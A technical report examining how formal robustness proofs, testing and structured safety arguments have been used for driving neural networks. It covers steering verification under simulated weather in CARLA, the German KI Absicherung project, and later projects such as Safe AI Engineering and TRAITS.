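Ghalan and colleagues tried three other approaches first. A physical formula for fog reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to the rendered ones. DeepCert may have the same problem, because its haze formula is a simpler version of the same idea. A dataset of real photographs pairs each image taken in adverse conditions with a clear one, but the two come from separate drives, so they also differ in viewpoint. A blend between two fixed images cannot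 represent the random element in CARLA's rain.

### From lane width to a steering tolerance

A bound on the steering angle is useful only if there is a limit to compare it with. The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves

(3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres

on each side. A constant steering error turns the car at a constant rate, so its sideways offset grows with the square of time. If the error lasts T seconds at speed v, in a car with wheelbase L, the largest acceptable error is

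2L × 0.668 / (v² T² × 1.2217) = 0.0120,

with L = 3.005 metres, v = 8.94 metres per second and T = 1.85 seconds. The factor 1.2217 is the maximum steering angle of 70 degrees in radians, so the tolerance is 0.0120 of that maximum, or about 0.84 degrees.

All these values except T come from the car, the road or the chosen speed. T is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T on the highway, using the steering error at which simulated laps began to fail, and then reused it on the urban road. The tolerance therefore depends partly on simulated driving tests. It also falls sharply as speed rises, and at 60 mph with the same T it would be one ninth as large, or less than a tenth of a degree.

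The verification then has three steps:

1. At each camera position, the researchers divide the range of s into 16 parts and use CROWN, a form of bound propagation, to bound how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image.
2. They average these deviations over all positions on the route, of which the urban road has 133.
3. They accept the network for that condition if the average cannot exceed the tolerance in either direction.

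In the second step, the strength may differ from one position to the next. The proof compares the network's output with its own output on the clear image, so it can also succeed for a network that steers badly in clear weather. Separate driving tests have to rule that out.

Averaging over the whole route creates a larger gap. It was introduced because a limit on the single worst image rejected networks that drove cleanly. At 20 mph, the car travels only 16.5 metres during an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, and successive camera positions are about 14 metres apart. If the steering error is five times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and zero at the other 131, the average is less than 8% of the tolerance, but the car would probably have left its lane. Errors to the left and right also cancel, even if they are a kilometre apart. An average over a few neighbouring positions would match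 the lane calculation better than either the worst image or the whole route.

### Where the bounds agreed with the driving

Ghalan and colleagues drove three laps for each combination of network and condition. In the table, "proved" means the bound stayed within the tolerance. It leaves out the clear condition, where the deviation is zero by construction.

| Road and network | ReLU units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
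| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway, clear-trained | 5,152 | Stayed in lane; proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 15,456 | Stayed in lane; proved | Stayed in lane; proved | Stayed in lane; proved |
| Urban road, clear-trained | 50,944 | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
| Urban road, mixed-trained | 101,888 | Stayed in lane; not proved | Stayed in lane; not proved | Stayed in lane; proved |

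The bounds and the driving agree in ten of the twelve cases, and no network with a proof left its lane. In the other two cases, the network had no proof but stayed in its lane. All six highway cases agree, but T came from highway driving, so they are not an independent check. The urban road is the better test of the method, and four of its six cases agree.

The distances from the lane centre are less reassuring, because on the urban road the car with the mixed-trained network strayed further in low sun, where the network has a proof, than at night, where it has none. The car strayed by up to 2.19 feet in low sun, which is the entire budget of 0.668 metres, but by only 1.00 foot at night.

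The missing proof looks more justified for fog, where the car used 1.95 of the 2.19 feet. When the researchers made sixteen more mixed-trained networks and drove 83 laps against a stricter limit, none passed. After ruling out network size and image resolution, they attribute the difficulty to the road, which has tighter bends than the highway.

### Failures between the tested conditions

On the urban road, the clear-trained network's average steering deviation is 0.69 times the tolerance at the full strength of the rendered fog, so a check of that condition alone would have accepted the network. The deviation peaks at 1.01 times the tolerance at strength s = 0.41. For low sun, the deviation is 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases and that verifying the whole range of strengths exposed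 them.

The driving results do not fully support this explanation. The car left its lane on every lap, but those laps were driven at full strength, where the average deviation was well within the tolerance. A weakness at s = 0.41 cannot have caused a failure at s = 1. The criterion missed the failures that occurred, and the bound gave the right verdict because of a different weakness. The criterion probably missed them because it averages over the route, and a short, large error could take the car out of its lane without changing the average much. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet run driving tests at the intermediate strengths and call their evidence preliminary.

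The fog result also depends on the calibrated constant T. A deviation of 1.01 times the tolerance would count as acceptable if T were 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85. The researchers report that the highway verdicts hold across a wide range of T, including a typical driver reaction time of about 1.5 seconds, but they make no such claim for the urban road. With T at 1.5 seconds, the deviation at the worst single strength of fog would drop to 0.66 times the tolerance, while the deviation under low sun would still exceed the tolerance, at 1.23 times.

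The mixed-trained network's proofs for fog and night are missing for a different reason. Its average deviation stays within the tolerance when the fog or night effect has the same strength at every camera position. It exceeds the tolerance only if the strength changes between positions in the least favourable pattern, reaching 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The network actually produces these deviations, so a tighter bound would not remove them. But fog would have to thicken and thin every 14 metres in that exact pattern. Patchy fog exists, so a supplier could reasonably keep some variation in the domain while limiting how quickly the strength can change along the road.

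### Pixel boxes and physically meaningful changes

Ghalan and colleagues object to the usual box or ball of pixel changes. One large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could produce, so a bound over it is uninformative about real disturbances. For large changes, the objection holds in practice, as it did for the rotated car. If part of the sky has a value of 0.8 by day and 0.05 at night, the box needs a tolerance of 0.75 for every pixel. It then also contains images very close to one of a road bending the other way, which requires different steering. A proof over this box would cover the night-time image, but no useful network could pass.

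The DeepCert experiments provide evidence that small boxes are also a poor guide to how networks handle haze. For one speed-limit sign, the smaller network 1A failed under independent pixel changes of 0.002, about half a brightness level, while 1B withstood changes up to 0.006. Under haze, however, 1A kept the right label up to a level of 0.62 and 1B only up to 0.53. For another sign, both networks had the same pixel tolerance, but 1A withstood twice as much haze. A supplier who chose a network by its pixel tolerance could therefore pick the one that handles fog worse.

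Small boxes are still useful because they cover sensor noise and deliberate attacks, which a blend does not. The blend is a straight line through the space of possible images, and an image one brightness level away from that line is outside the domain. A network verified for every strength of fog could therefore still fail in fog with slight camera noise. Verifying a narrow box around each point on the line would cover both fog and noise, but the bounds would be looser.

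The intermediate images may also be unrealistic, since only the two ends of the blend are renders. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Suppose the full-strength image has a visibility of 100 metres. Under the physical model, at s = 0.5, an object 20 metres away looks as it would with a visibility of about 250 metres, while an object 80 metres away looks as it would with about 480 metres. No uniform fog produces both. The blend shows the distant road too clearly, which matters because seeing that part of the road helps a driver or a network anticipate a bend.

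The low-sun blend has a similar problem. In the full-strength image of the urban road, the terrain shades the whole road. As the real sun sinks, the edge of that shadow would move across the road, but the blend darkens the whole road evenly. A network that mistakes a shadow edge for a lane marking could pass at every strength of the blend and still fail when a real shadow crosses the road.

The bounds are valid for the blends, but it is still unknown whether the blends are an adequate proxy for the weather. The researchers could check this directly by rendering fog at several intermediate densities in the simulator and comparing the network's steering on those images with its steering on the nearest blends. If the differences were small compared with the tolerance, the proofs would support a claim about fog in CARLA. A claim about fog on a real road would need further evidence, because the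 study took place entirely in simulation, with one camera, a constant speed and no turns at intersections.

### What the proofs added to testing

The truck image and the urban road show the same weakness in ordinary testing. A network can fail at a moderate level of disturbance and recover at a higher one, so passing the most severe test does not show that it would pass milder ones. In both cases, though, denser testing would have exposed the problem. Testing the truck image at haze levels in steps of 0.05 would have found the wrong label at 0.10.

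Ghalan and colleagues argue that their domain is too large to sample, since ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations. But their criterion is an average to which each position contributes separately, so the worst combination is simply the worst strength at each position, and finding it takes 1,330 runs of the network. The proof adds the assurance that nothing worse lies between the ten strengths, and it takes a few minutes of computing per case, about as long as a simulated drive. That is a real gain, but a much smaller one than if sampling had required testing all 10¹³³ combinations.

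Suppliers therefore face a trade-off between how much a proof adds to testing and how closely it reflects weather. A box of independent pixel changes has far too many dimensions to test exhaustively, so a proof adds a great deal, but the changes it covers represent weather poorly. A blend or a haze level is closer to real weather, but it has only one unknown, so dense testing can provide most of the same evidence. Proofs may be most useful when several physical changes vary together. With fog, brightness, glare, camera tilt and blur at 100 levels each, every image has ten billion versions, too many to test routinely, but a verification tool would have only five unknowns to bound. Neither case covers such combinations, although Ghalan and colleagues plan to combine disturbances in future work.

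## How KI Absicherung built its evidence

The stop-sign and steering studies each dealt with one kind of network. From 2019 to 2022, much of the German car industry worked in the KI Absicherung project (roughly, "AI assurance") on a general procedure for producing safety evidence. The partners built pedestrian detectors, looked for their weaknesses and developed safety arguments for them. Their published accounts describe a lot of testing and measurement but very little formal verification.

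### Partners, task and data

KI Absicherung grew out of a flagship initiative on autonomous and connected driving by the VDA, the German Association of the Automotive Industry, according to *AI assurance*, a page by Fraunhofer IKS, one of the institutes involved. The project ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022, led by Volkswagen with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS as co-lead. Hüger (2021), in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, a talk for Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, puts the budget at €41 million, including €19.2 million from the federal economics ministry. Hüger counts 24 partners and Fraunhofer IKS counts 28, probably because Fraunhofer IKS includes the four external partners that Bär lists separately in *KI Absicherung*.

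The partners chose a single task, detecting pedestrians in one frame from a camera or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The network processes each frame separately. This suits formal verification because the network is then a function of one input, and the tool needs no model of how the scene develops. Opel's version drew two-dimensional boxes around pedestrians, BMW's drew three-dimensional ones, and Heidelberg University's estimated body pose.

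Four subprojects did the technical work, and a fifth handled management and contact with standards bodies. The first developed the detectors, the second generated synthetic images, the third produced methods for finding and reducing weaknesses, and the fourth combined the results into an overall assurance strategy. In *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, the final report of the supplier Valeo, Nagel (2022) counts 147 results, including 81 documents, 31 pieces of software and 11 trained networks.

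Nagel gives several reasons for using synthetic images. People have to label real images by hand, privacy law restricts filming in public, and nobody can safely stage a child running into the road. Testing on the road alone would take an estimated 240 million kilometres after every change to the system. A simulator has each pedestrian's position and can label the images automatically. It can also render the same scene in clear weather and in fog, which Ghalan and colleagues later needed for their proofs. But results on rendered pedestrians support a claim about real ones only if the images are realistic enough, which the supplier has to show separately.

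Valeo also led the work on describing the detector's input space. It developed an ontology, a structured vocabulary of objects and their properties, for pedestrians at a road junction, and the project planned a machine-readable format for such descriptions. These resemble the clearly defined attributes that ISO/IEC 24029-2 has required for a domain since 2023. They could have served as a starting point for proofs, but the tasks that Nagel lists use them to check how well the data covered the input space.

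### From a suspected weakness to a place in the argument

The procedure starts by specifying what the detector has to achieve. Nagel describes a "safety contract", an idea from software engineering that pairs assumptions about the input with guarantees about the output. For the front camera in the running example, the assumption could be that a pedestrian is at least 60 pixels tall and at least 70% visible, and the guarantee that the detector draws a box around that pedestrian.

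The contract splits the remaining work into validation and verification. Validation means checking whether a detector that meets the contract also achieves the safety goal, for instance through expert review. Verification means checking whether a particular detector meets the contract. Nagel gives structured testing with suitable metrics as an example.

A contract of this kind has the same logical form as the properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2: for every input that satisfies the assumptions, the output satisfies the guarantee. A formal tool could in principle check such a statement if somebody could define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Nobody can, so it was reasonable for the project to rely on tests at this level.

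The next step is to identify what could cause the detector to break the contract. Hüger calls these causes "DNN-specific safety concerns" (DNN stands for deep neural network). *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview by a researcher at the supplier Continental, lists twelve. Half concern data, such as wrong labels or a training set that does not represent road conditions. Others include unreliable confidence scores and brittleness, meaning that perturbations of the input can disrupt the output.

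Hüger uses brittleness to show how the procedure continues:

1. The team turns the concern into a requirement. The detector has to keep performing under reasonable perturbations, and the team works out what is reasonable from the operational design domain (ODD), the data and the sensor's specifications.
2. It chooses a metric, in this case the detector's performance on corrupted images.
3. It applies a countermeasure, such as a different way of training.
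4. It measures again, and the effect on the metric becomes the evidence.
5. It attaches this evidence to a claim in the assurance argument.

The project drew its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

One of Hüger's countermeasures is AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered versions of a training image into one. The talk describes an evaluation on 14 kinds of real-world corruption that were not used in training. Testing on new corruptions matters because good results on familiar ones could mean only that the network has learned those particular corruptions.

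A second countermeasure, the Wiener filter, protects against adversarial examples. These barely change how an image looks, but they leave visible traces in its frequencies, which describe how strongly brightness varies at coarse and fine scales. The filter converts the image to frequencies, multiplies them by factors calculated in advance, and converts the result back into an image for the network. A robustness proof for the network alone would not cover the filter and network together, but a verification tool could treat the filter as an extra first layer because all its steps are weighted sums.

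Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians in corrupted images before AugMix training and 88% afterwards. The increase is evidence that the training helped against these corruptions, but not that missing the other 12% is acceptable or that the detector works at untested corruption strengths.

The project set up what Hüger calls "evidence workstreams" to connect the measurements with the argument. The developer of a method worked with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy" to produce a metric, a test strategy and a small GSN diagram. This was sensible because a machine learning specialist may not know what a safety claim needs, and a safety engineer may be unaware of a metric's omissions. Hüger reports that the partners developed and evaluated about 80 mechanisms. Valeo's report includes GSN diagrams for a workstream on brittleness and for the robustness of a network to various perturbations.

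### Formal verification in the project's survey

The consortium's fullest published account of the available methods is *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021), a survey with 41 authors. It discusses verification under two headings, "Formal Testing" and "Black Box Methods". The part on formal testing covers proof methods in two sentences and a clause. It cites other researchers' work, such as proofs with SMT solvers, and reports no proof by the consortium.

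Houben and colleagues argue that local testing around valid images is usually more practical than "fully formal verification", because safety properties only have to hold for real images, which make up a tiny and unknown part of all possible pixel combinations. This is a strong objection to proving a global property of a camera network, but a much weaker one to a local proof, which starts from a real image and covers only its close neighbours.

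In the survey, formal testing means testing with some formal steps, for example verification in the local vicinity of test samples. A local robustness proof, which is formal verification under ISO/IEC 24029-2, could therefore count as "formal testing" in the survey. Anyone who searches the project's documents only for "formal verification" could miss relevant work.

The survey's second objection is that a proof needs a formal description of the inputs and of the property, which is hard to write for something like the content of an image. This rules out a proof that a detector finds every pedestrian. A local property avoids the difficulty because a human annotator supplies the correct label for an image, and verification only checks whether the network keeps that label for inputs near the image.

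The last objection concerns computing time. According to Houben and colleagues, proof methods usually have to trade it against the precision or completeness of the result. The inconclusive interval bounds for the small two-input network showed that this trade-off still exists, but current tools can handle much larger networks than the tools available in 2021 could.

Houben and colleagues also criticize testing, pointing out that test generators may never reach their coverage goals and that useful perturbations are hard to specify. They expect that a complete safety argument will often need a variety of mechanisms, because most mechanisms address only one weakness. This remark applies to safety mechanisms in general, but it is the closest the survey comes to describing formal verification as complementary evidence.

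### What "offline verification" meant

Schwalbe's overview, from a year after the project ended, classifies formal verification more clearly, listing it under "Offline Verification" next to formal testing. Offline verification happens before the network goes into service, while online verification uses monitors and similar safeguards during operation.

Schwalbe lists three goals for formal verification:

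- a counterexample;
- a validity range, which corresponds to the open-ended form of stability in ISO/IEC 24029-2;
- a reachable set, which contains the outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs.

The list includes layer-by-layer bounds, optimisation, search and solvers, so it largely overlaps with Clause 6 of the standard. Schwalbe does not report applying any of these methods to the project's detectors.

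The heading "Offline Verification" also covers heatmaps, which colour an image according to how strongly each part influenced the network's output. This helps to interpret the goal of "Offline Verifikation" in the final report of umlaut, a consulting and engineering company that worked on heatmaps for the project. Umlaut planned to develop a verification measure based on heatmaps. Its summary mentions no mathematical proof, although the term could suggest one.

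A heatmap describes the network's behaviour on one image. Suppose a check on 10,000 images shows that the most influential pixels lie on the pedestrian in 97% of them. This is useful evidence about what the detector relies on, but it is still a test result, because the most influential pixels could lie elsewhere in the next image. The check is closest to the relevance property in ISO/IEC 24029-2. To make it formal, umlaut would have had to show that the influential pixels stay on the pedestrian for every image in a defined domain.

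Logical notation can be misleading in the same way. In one of Schwalbe's examples, the rule is that any pixel belonging to a head must also belong to a person:

for every pixel p: isHead(p) → isPerson(p).

The method extracts the concept "head" from the network's internal values and evaluates the rule on new images. Because the evidence comes from samples even though the rule is formal, an assessor who finds such a rule in a safety case should ask whether a tool proved it over a whole domain or only checked it on a dataset.

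### What the partners worked on

Nagel argues that testing alone cannot make AI safe enough for automated driving. Testing is expensive, adversarial examples exist, and nobody knows how stable a trained network is or which features it has learned to use. Formal verification addresses at least two of these problems, adversarial examples and unknown stability. Valeo's tasks, however, used other methods, which included heatmaps, deliberate manipulation of input data, consistency between video frames and a search for rare difficult cases.

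For that search, Valeo used a method that Nagel calls "DeepExplore". This is probably DeepXplore, which Houben and colleagues describe as a way of comparing several networks trained for the same task. If one network finds a pedestrian and another does not, at least one of them is wrong, so engineers can find interesting images without labelling them first. The method cannot reveal a weakness that all the networks share.

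The Munich research institute fortiss describes work on coverage-guided "fuzz testing" on its page *KI Absicherung*. This method repeatedly alters inputs and prioritises those that trigger new behaviour, for example by activating neurons that earlier tests left inactive. High coverage is weak evidence of robustness. In the small network from the discussion of formal methods, the single input (0.7, 0.6) activates both neurons and gets the correct label with a lead of 0.6. Neuron coverage is therefore 100%, although the network fails at (0.7, 0.3).

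fortiss also worked on a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for its weights and can therefore estimate how uncertain its output is. Hüger describes a cheaper approach called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with different neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Either method can warn the rest of the system about a doubtful detection. But the variants may also agree on a wrong answer, so low uncertainty does not prove that the detection is correct.

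Another task at fortiss comes closest to formal robustness verification. The institute set out to compute the largest perturbation a network tolerates while its detections stay correct, which is an open-ended stability question. It does not say whether it used proofs or a search for failures. This matters because a search can overestimate the tolerance, as DeepCert's did for the truck image, while a sound proof can only underestimate it.

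| Method | Partner | What the result can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmaps | umlaut, Valeo | Which parts of an image influenced the output |
| Altered inputs and fuzz testing | Valeo, fortiss | Failures on the inputs tried |
| Performance on corrupted images | Volkswagen | How often the detector succeeds under chosen corruptions |
| Uncertainty estimates | fortiss, Volkswagen | Which outputs deserve less trust |
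| Largest tolerable perturbation | fortiss | A guaranteed tolerance if proved, otherwise an estimate |

Other accounts of the project also make it unlikely that formal proofs played a major part. The Berlin company neurocat, a subcontractor, supplied methods for finding gaps in the test data and recommendations for testing object detectors. Bär lists eight papers from the project, on subjects such as adversarial attacks, majority voting between networks and consistency over time, and none has formal verification in its title. These accounts cover only some of the partners, so the 147 results may still include a formal study.

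### A proof about the safety argument

In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) applied a theorem prover to the safety argument for a pedestrian detection problem. All three worked at Fraunhofer IKS, which contributed to KI Absicherung's assurance strategy, but they acknowledge only Bavarian funding for the institute. The paper is therefore better described as work by a project partner than as a confirmed project result.

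Cheng and colleagues show that a higher intersection over union (IoU), the measure of overlap that Hawkins used for stop signs, does not always mean a safer detection. Suppose a pedestrian occupies a box of 40 by 100 pixels. A predicted box of 30 by 100 pixels inside it has an IoU of 0.75, but leaves a quarter of the pedestrian's box uncovered. A predicted box of 80 by 130 pixels that contains the whole pedestrian has an IoU of only 0.38. If the car avoids the predicted area but keeps no extra distance, only the second box is safe. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box fully contains the labelled one.

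Their countermeasure enlarges every box that the detector produces. For each box in the training data that does not cover its pedestrian, they measure how much wider and taller it would have to be, then take the largest width factor and the largest height factor. In their example, the width factors are 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and the height factors are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, so the car makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall.

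Enlarging the boxes is simple, but it more than doubles the area of each one and could make the car brake for empty road. Cheng and colleagues address only imprecise boxes. Their method cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian completely, because there is no box to enlarge.

They first argued for the safety goal, G1, from two claims:

- E1: the training data faithfully represent the ODD.
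- E2: on the training data, the enlarged box always covers the labelled box.
- G1: in the ODD, the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian.

Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into logic and found that G1 did not follow from E1 and E2, although the argument looks convincing in a diagram. E2 is about the box that an annotator drew, whereas G1 is about the actual pedestrian. If the annotator cut off an outstretched arm, the enlarged box could cover the annotator's box and still miss the arm.

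They therefore added two claims:

- E3: on the training data, the labelled box always contains the pedestrian.
- E4: if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The proof now takes two steps. For every training image, the enlarged box covers the label (E2) and the label covers the pedestrian (E3), so the enlarged box covers the pedestrian (E4). E1 then extends this result from the training data to the ODD, which gives G1. Cheng and colleagues checked the proof with PVS, an interactive theorem prover.

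The practical benefit is the discovery of E3, which gives the supplier the specific task of checking that the annotators' boxes are large enough. The original diagram did not show that this check was needed. Finding the gap took four short formulas and no analysis of the network's weights, so the technique works for a detector of any size.

The PVS proof establishes only that G1 follows from the four claims, which it uses as axioms without checking whether they are true. The detector and the enlargement step appear in the proof as functions without definitions, so it would work equally well for a different detector, or for a post-processor that left the boxes unchanged, as long as E2 held. The proof does not show how the detector reacts when an image changes, so it is not evidence of robustness.

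E1 shows how much can depend on an axiom. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an extremely strong version to keep the example simple. In their formula, any relation that holds between the detector's output and some function of the image throughout the training data must also hold throughout the ODD, even if the relation is artificial. Suppose a function returns one box for every training image and a different box for every other image. The statement "this function returns the first box" is true for all training images, so by E1 it must also be true for all images in the ODD. That is possible only if the training set already contains every image in the ODD, which no real dataset does.

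The proof needs only the weaker assumption that if the enlarged box covers the pedestrian in every training image, it also does so in every image from the ODD. This assumption could at least be true, but justifying it is most of the safety problem. Detectors usually perform better on their training images than on new ones, so the factors 1.9 and 1.2 may be too small on the road. Tests on separate images could support a claim about how often the enlarged box fails, but could not show that it never does. Cheng and colleagues list a more realistic version of E1, with measurable evidence, as future work.

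Some safety researchers use Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical way of combining degrees of belief, to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in the evidence supporting it. This calculation could turn full confidence in E1 and E2 into full confidence in G1, even though G1 does not follow without E3. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated value is at best an upper bound.

This criticism is relevant to KI Absicherung because Nagel reports that the project applied Dempster–Shafer theory to a simplified robustness argument as an example. Suppose the calculation for such an argument yields 95% confidence that a detector is robust, based on good results under noise and fog. If the argument omits the claim that the simulated fog resembles real fog, the 95% does not account for doubt about that claim. A supplier should therefore check that the claims are logically sufficient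 to support the conclusion before assigning numbers to them.

### Required, complementary or optional?

None of these accounts specifies whether formal verification is required, complementary or optional, so its status has to be inferred. It was clearly not required, because a research consortium cannot impose obligations on the industry and Nagel gives structured testing as an acceptable way to verify a safety contract. The project's stated aim was to support an industry consensus on a test strategy for AI.

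Formal verification in KI Absicherung is best described as optional and complementary. Schwalbe lists it alongside testing, and Houben and colleagues expect safety arguments to combine several mechanisms. The partners seem to have made little use of formal verification. Their accounts describe no trial in which proofs failed or added nothing, so the project provides no experimental evidence against the method.

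A supplier can cite KI Absicherung as a precedent for organising a safety argument around tests, metrics and countermeasures, but not as proof that tests are sufficient, because Nagel warned against relying on testing alone. The project responded to that warning mainly by developing heatmaps, uncertainty estimates, monitors and better training, so the warning does not amount to a demand for formal verification.

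### What has changed since the project

The project's technical assessments describe the state of the field between 2019 and 2022. Verification tools have since become much stronger, as the 2025 competition results show. The survey's objection that proofs take too much computation is therefore no longer a reason to omit them for a small classifier, although it still applies to a complete detector at full camera resolution.

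Specifying a property has also become easier. When Hüger gave the talk in September 2021, ISO/IEC 24029-2 did not exist, and an ISO document on road vehicles, safety and AI was still a proposal. Suppliers can now use ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, to write a stability criterion and ISO/PAS 8800 to structure the wider argument. Neither document specifies which fog images are realistic, so the survey's concern about specifying useful perturbations still applies.

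*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) argues that a simple verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" hides the difference between marginal and severe violations. A pedestrian detector's bounding box would violate Cheng and colleagues' definition whether it was one pixel too narrow or missed half the body, but the two errors call for very different responses.

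A German project at the Technical University of Munich has also focused mainly on proof methods. *Vertrauenswürdige KI mittels Propagation von Mengen (TRAITS)* (Althoff, 2025) describes its work on trustworthy AI through set propagation, the idea behind bound propagation.

A supplier who follows KI Absicherung's procedure can add proofs without changing the procedure's structure. To measure brittleness, for example, the supplier could keep the metric for performance on corrupted images and add a metric for the share of critical images with a proven tolerance.

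## Later German projects and guidance

In May 2022, a month before KI Absicherung ended, Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI took stock of how to audit AI. They reported in Fraunhofer HHI's *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022) that many audit methods and tools were still research topics and not yet practical. (The federal office uses the initials BSI, like the British standards body, but the two are unrelated.)

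German projects have since worked on safety arguments, run-time checks and audit tests, but none is known to require a formal robustness proof of a neural network.

| Project or document | Subject | Main kind of evidence | Robustness proof of a network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe AI Engineering, 2025–2028 | Pedestrian detection | Contracts, metrics and a formalised safety argument | Not among the announced tasks |
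| TRAITS, 2021–2024 | Control of vehicles and robots | Proofs about each proposed action, at run time | Absent; the proofs concern motion |
| AIMobilityAuditPrep, 2022 | Audits of AI in vehicles | Measurements and documents | Absent from the worked audit |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Trustworthiness of autonomous systems | Procedures, quality criteria and test methods | Unconfirmed |
| safe.trAIn, 2022–2025 | Driverless regional train | Metrics, targeted tests and monitoring | Surveyed, but not a pillar of the safety argument |

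### Safe AI Engineering

Safe AI Engineering builds directly on KI Absicherung. It runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with a budget of €34.5 million. The 24 partners include Bosch, Continental, Mercedes-Benz, Porsche, ZF and the testing company TÜV AI.Lab. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinates the project with the software company Luxoft, according to DLR's web page *Safe AI Engineering*. The partners are again working on pedestrian detection, in three use cases of increasing complexity, but this time they cover the whole life cycle of the AI function, including monitoring on the road.

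Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes the institute as co-leader of the work on the "formal underpinning" of the safety argument. All the tasks that the institute lists concern this argument, rather than proofs about the detector. Its researchers derive technical safety requirements and acceptance criteria from standards, analyse how causes and effects contribute to uncertainty, and write the requirements as design contracts. They then aim to show that the argument is valid and calculate how far the system fulfils each contract. The standards used in the project include ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

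Contracts let engineers check whether the parts of a system fit together. If the detector guarantees a pedestrian's position to within 0.5 metres and the braking function assumes an error of no more than 1 metre, the two contracts are compatible because the guarantee is stricter than the assumption. A theorem prover could check this step, as one did for Cheng and colleagues' argument at the same institute, but it would not show whether the detector's error stays within 0.5 metres.

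The "degree" of fulfilment also suggests a statistical approach. For example, a contract might allow the detector to break its guarantee in at most one case in 1,000. If 10,000 independent tests produce four failures, the supplier can claim with more than 95% confidence that the detector fulfils the contract, because a detector with a true failure rate of 0.1% would produce four or fewer failures only about 3% of the time. A robustness property has no comparable degree because it either holds for the whole domain or does not.

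Fraunhofer IKS takes a similarly empirical approach in its services for industry. In *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*, it offers to build "empirically robust safety arguments" from measurements such as detection accuracy, localisation accuracy and collision rate.

The project was due to present its latest findings at a midterm event in Hanover on 16 September 2026. The announcement, IAA TRANSPORTATION's *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event*, listed talks and demonstrations on methods and standards but gave no results, so it is unconfirmed whether any partner has tried to verify the detector formally. The project still had 17 months to run after the event.

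### "Proof" in German safety documents

Translation from German makes the status of formal methods harder to judge. German engineers call a safety case a *Sicherheitsnachweis*, and *Nachweis* can mean evidence, demonstration or proof. The full title of Fraunhofer IKS's page *Safety Assurance* includes the phrase "stringent safety proofs for AI", but the page describes a structured chain of argument.

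*Beweis*, the usual German word for a mathematical proof, can also mean something weaker. Feifel's dissertation *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, defended in December 2025, uses "überprüfbare Beweise" in the German summary where the English abstract has "verifiable evidence". In both, the evidence consists of metrics, some for how well the network detects pedestrians and others for how far its interpretable design contributes to safety.

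Feifel nevertheless opens with a robustness failure. When salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, is added to an image, a state-of-the-art detector no longer finds the pedestrian directly in front of the car. In ISO/IEC 24029-2's terms, this image would be a counterexample to a stability criterion that covered such noise. Feifel responds by designing a detector that recognises body parts, so that people can see what a detection is based on. This may help engineers find the cause of a failure, but it does not show that the detector will withstand noise in other images.

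An assessor who reads the word "proof" in a German document, or in a translation of one, should look for a stated property, a domain and a verification tool. If all three are missing, the word probably means an argument or a test result.

### TRAITS and proofs at run time

TRAITS produced mathematical proofs, unlike the industry projects. It ran at the Technical University of Munich from October 2021 to September 2024, with about €255,000 in federal funding. Frehse coordinated the Franco-German programme, and the other partner was the French engineering school ENSTA.

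The "set propagation" in the project's title does not refer to pushing sets of images through a network. Althoff instead describes a safety layer that sits between a learned controller and the machine it controls. The sets contain physical states, such as positions and speeds, and the layer propagates them through a model of the machine:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. The layer calculates every state that the machine could reach over a short period, allowing for disturbances.
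3. It permits the action if none of these states is forbidden and the machine ends up in a set of states where a controller can keep it safe indefinitely.
4. Otherwise, a fail-safe controller takes over and brings the machine to a safe state.

The third step depends on an invariant set. If f gives the next state from the current state x, the action u and the disturbance w, then S is invariant if

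for all x in S there is an action u such that, for all permitted w: f(x, u, w) is in S.

Without such a set, the layer would have to calculate reachable states infinitely far ahead, because an action that is safe for three seconds could still make a crash unavoidable in the fourth.

Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and a stationary obstacle is d metres ahead. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop. All states with v²/16 ≤ d form an invariant set, because the car can always stop in time from there. At 50 km/h, it needs 12.1 metres. If the network's output is to hold this speed for another half second, the car would travel 6.9 metres in that time. With a gap of 30 metres, 23.1 would remain, so the layer permits the action. With a gap of 18 metres, only 11.1 would remain, so the layer rejects the action and brakes while the car can still stop in time.

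Althoff reports invariant sets for twelve benchmark systems with 2 to 20 state variables. The calculations took 3.1 to 116.4 seconds. A multicopter with six state variables needed 36.5 seconds, and a chemical reactor with four needed 57.5. In a separate scaling test on chains of coupled masses, the time rose from 5.7 seconds for one mass to 116.4 for ten, although nine masses took 205.4. According to Althoff, earlier approaches had handled only systems with few dimensions. None of the twelve systems is a car, and a calculation that takes a minute is too slow to run while driving, so a developer would have to calculate the invariant set in advance.

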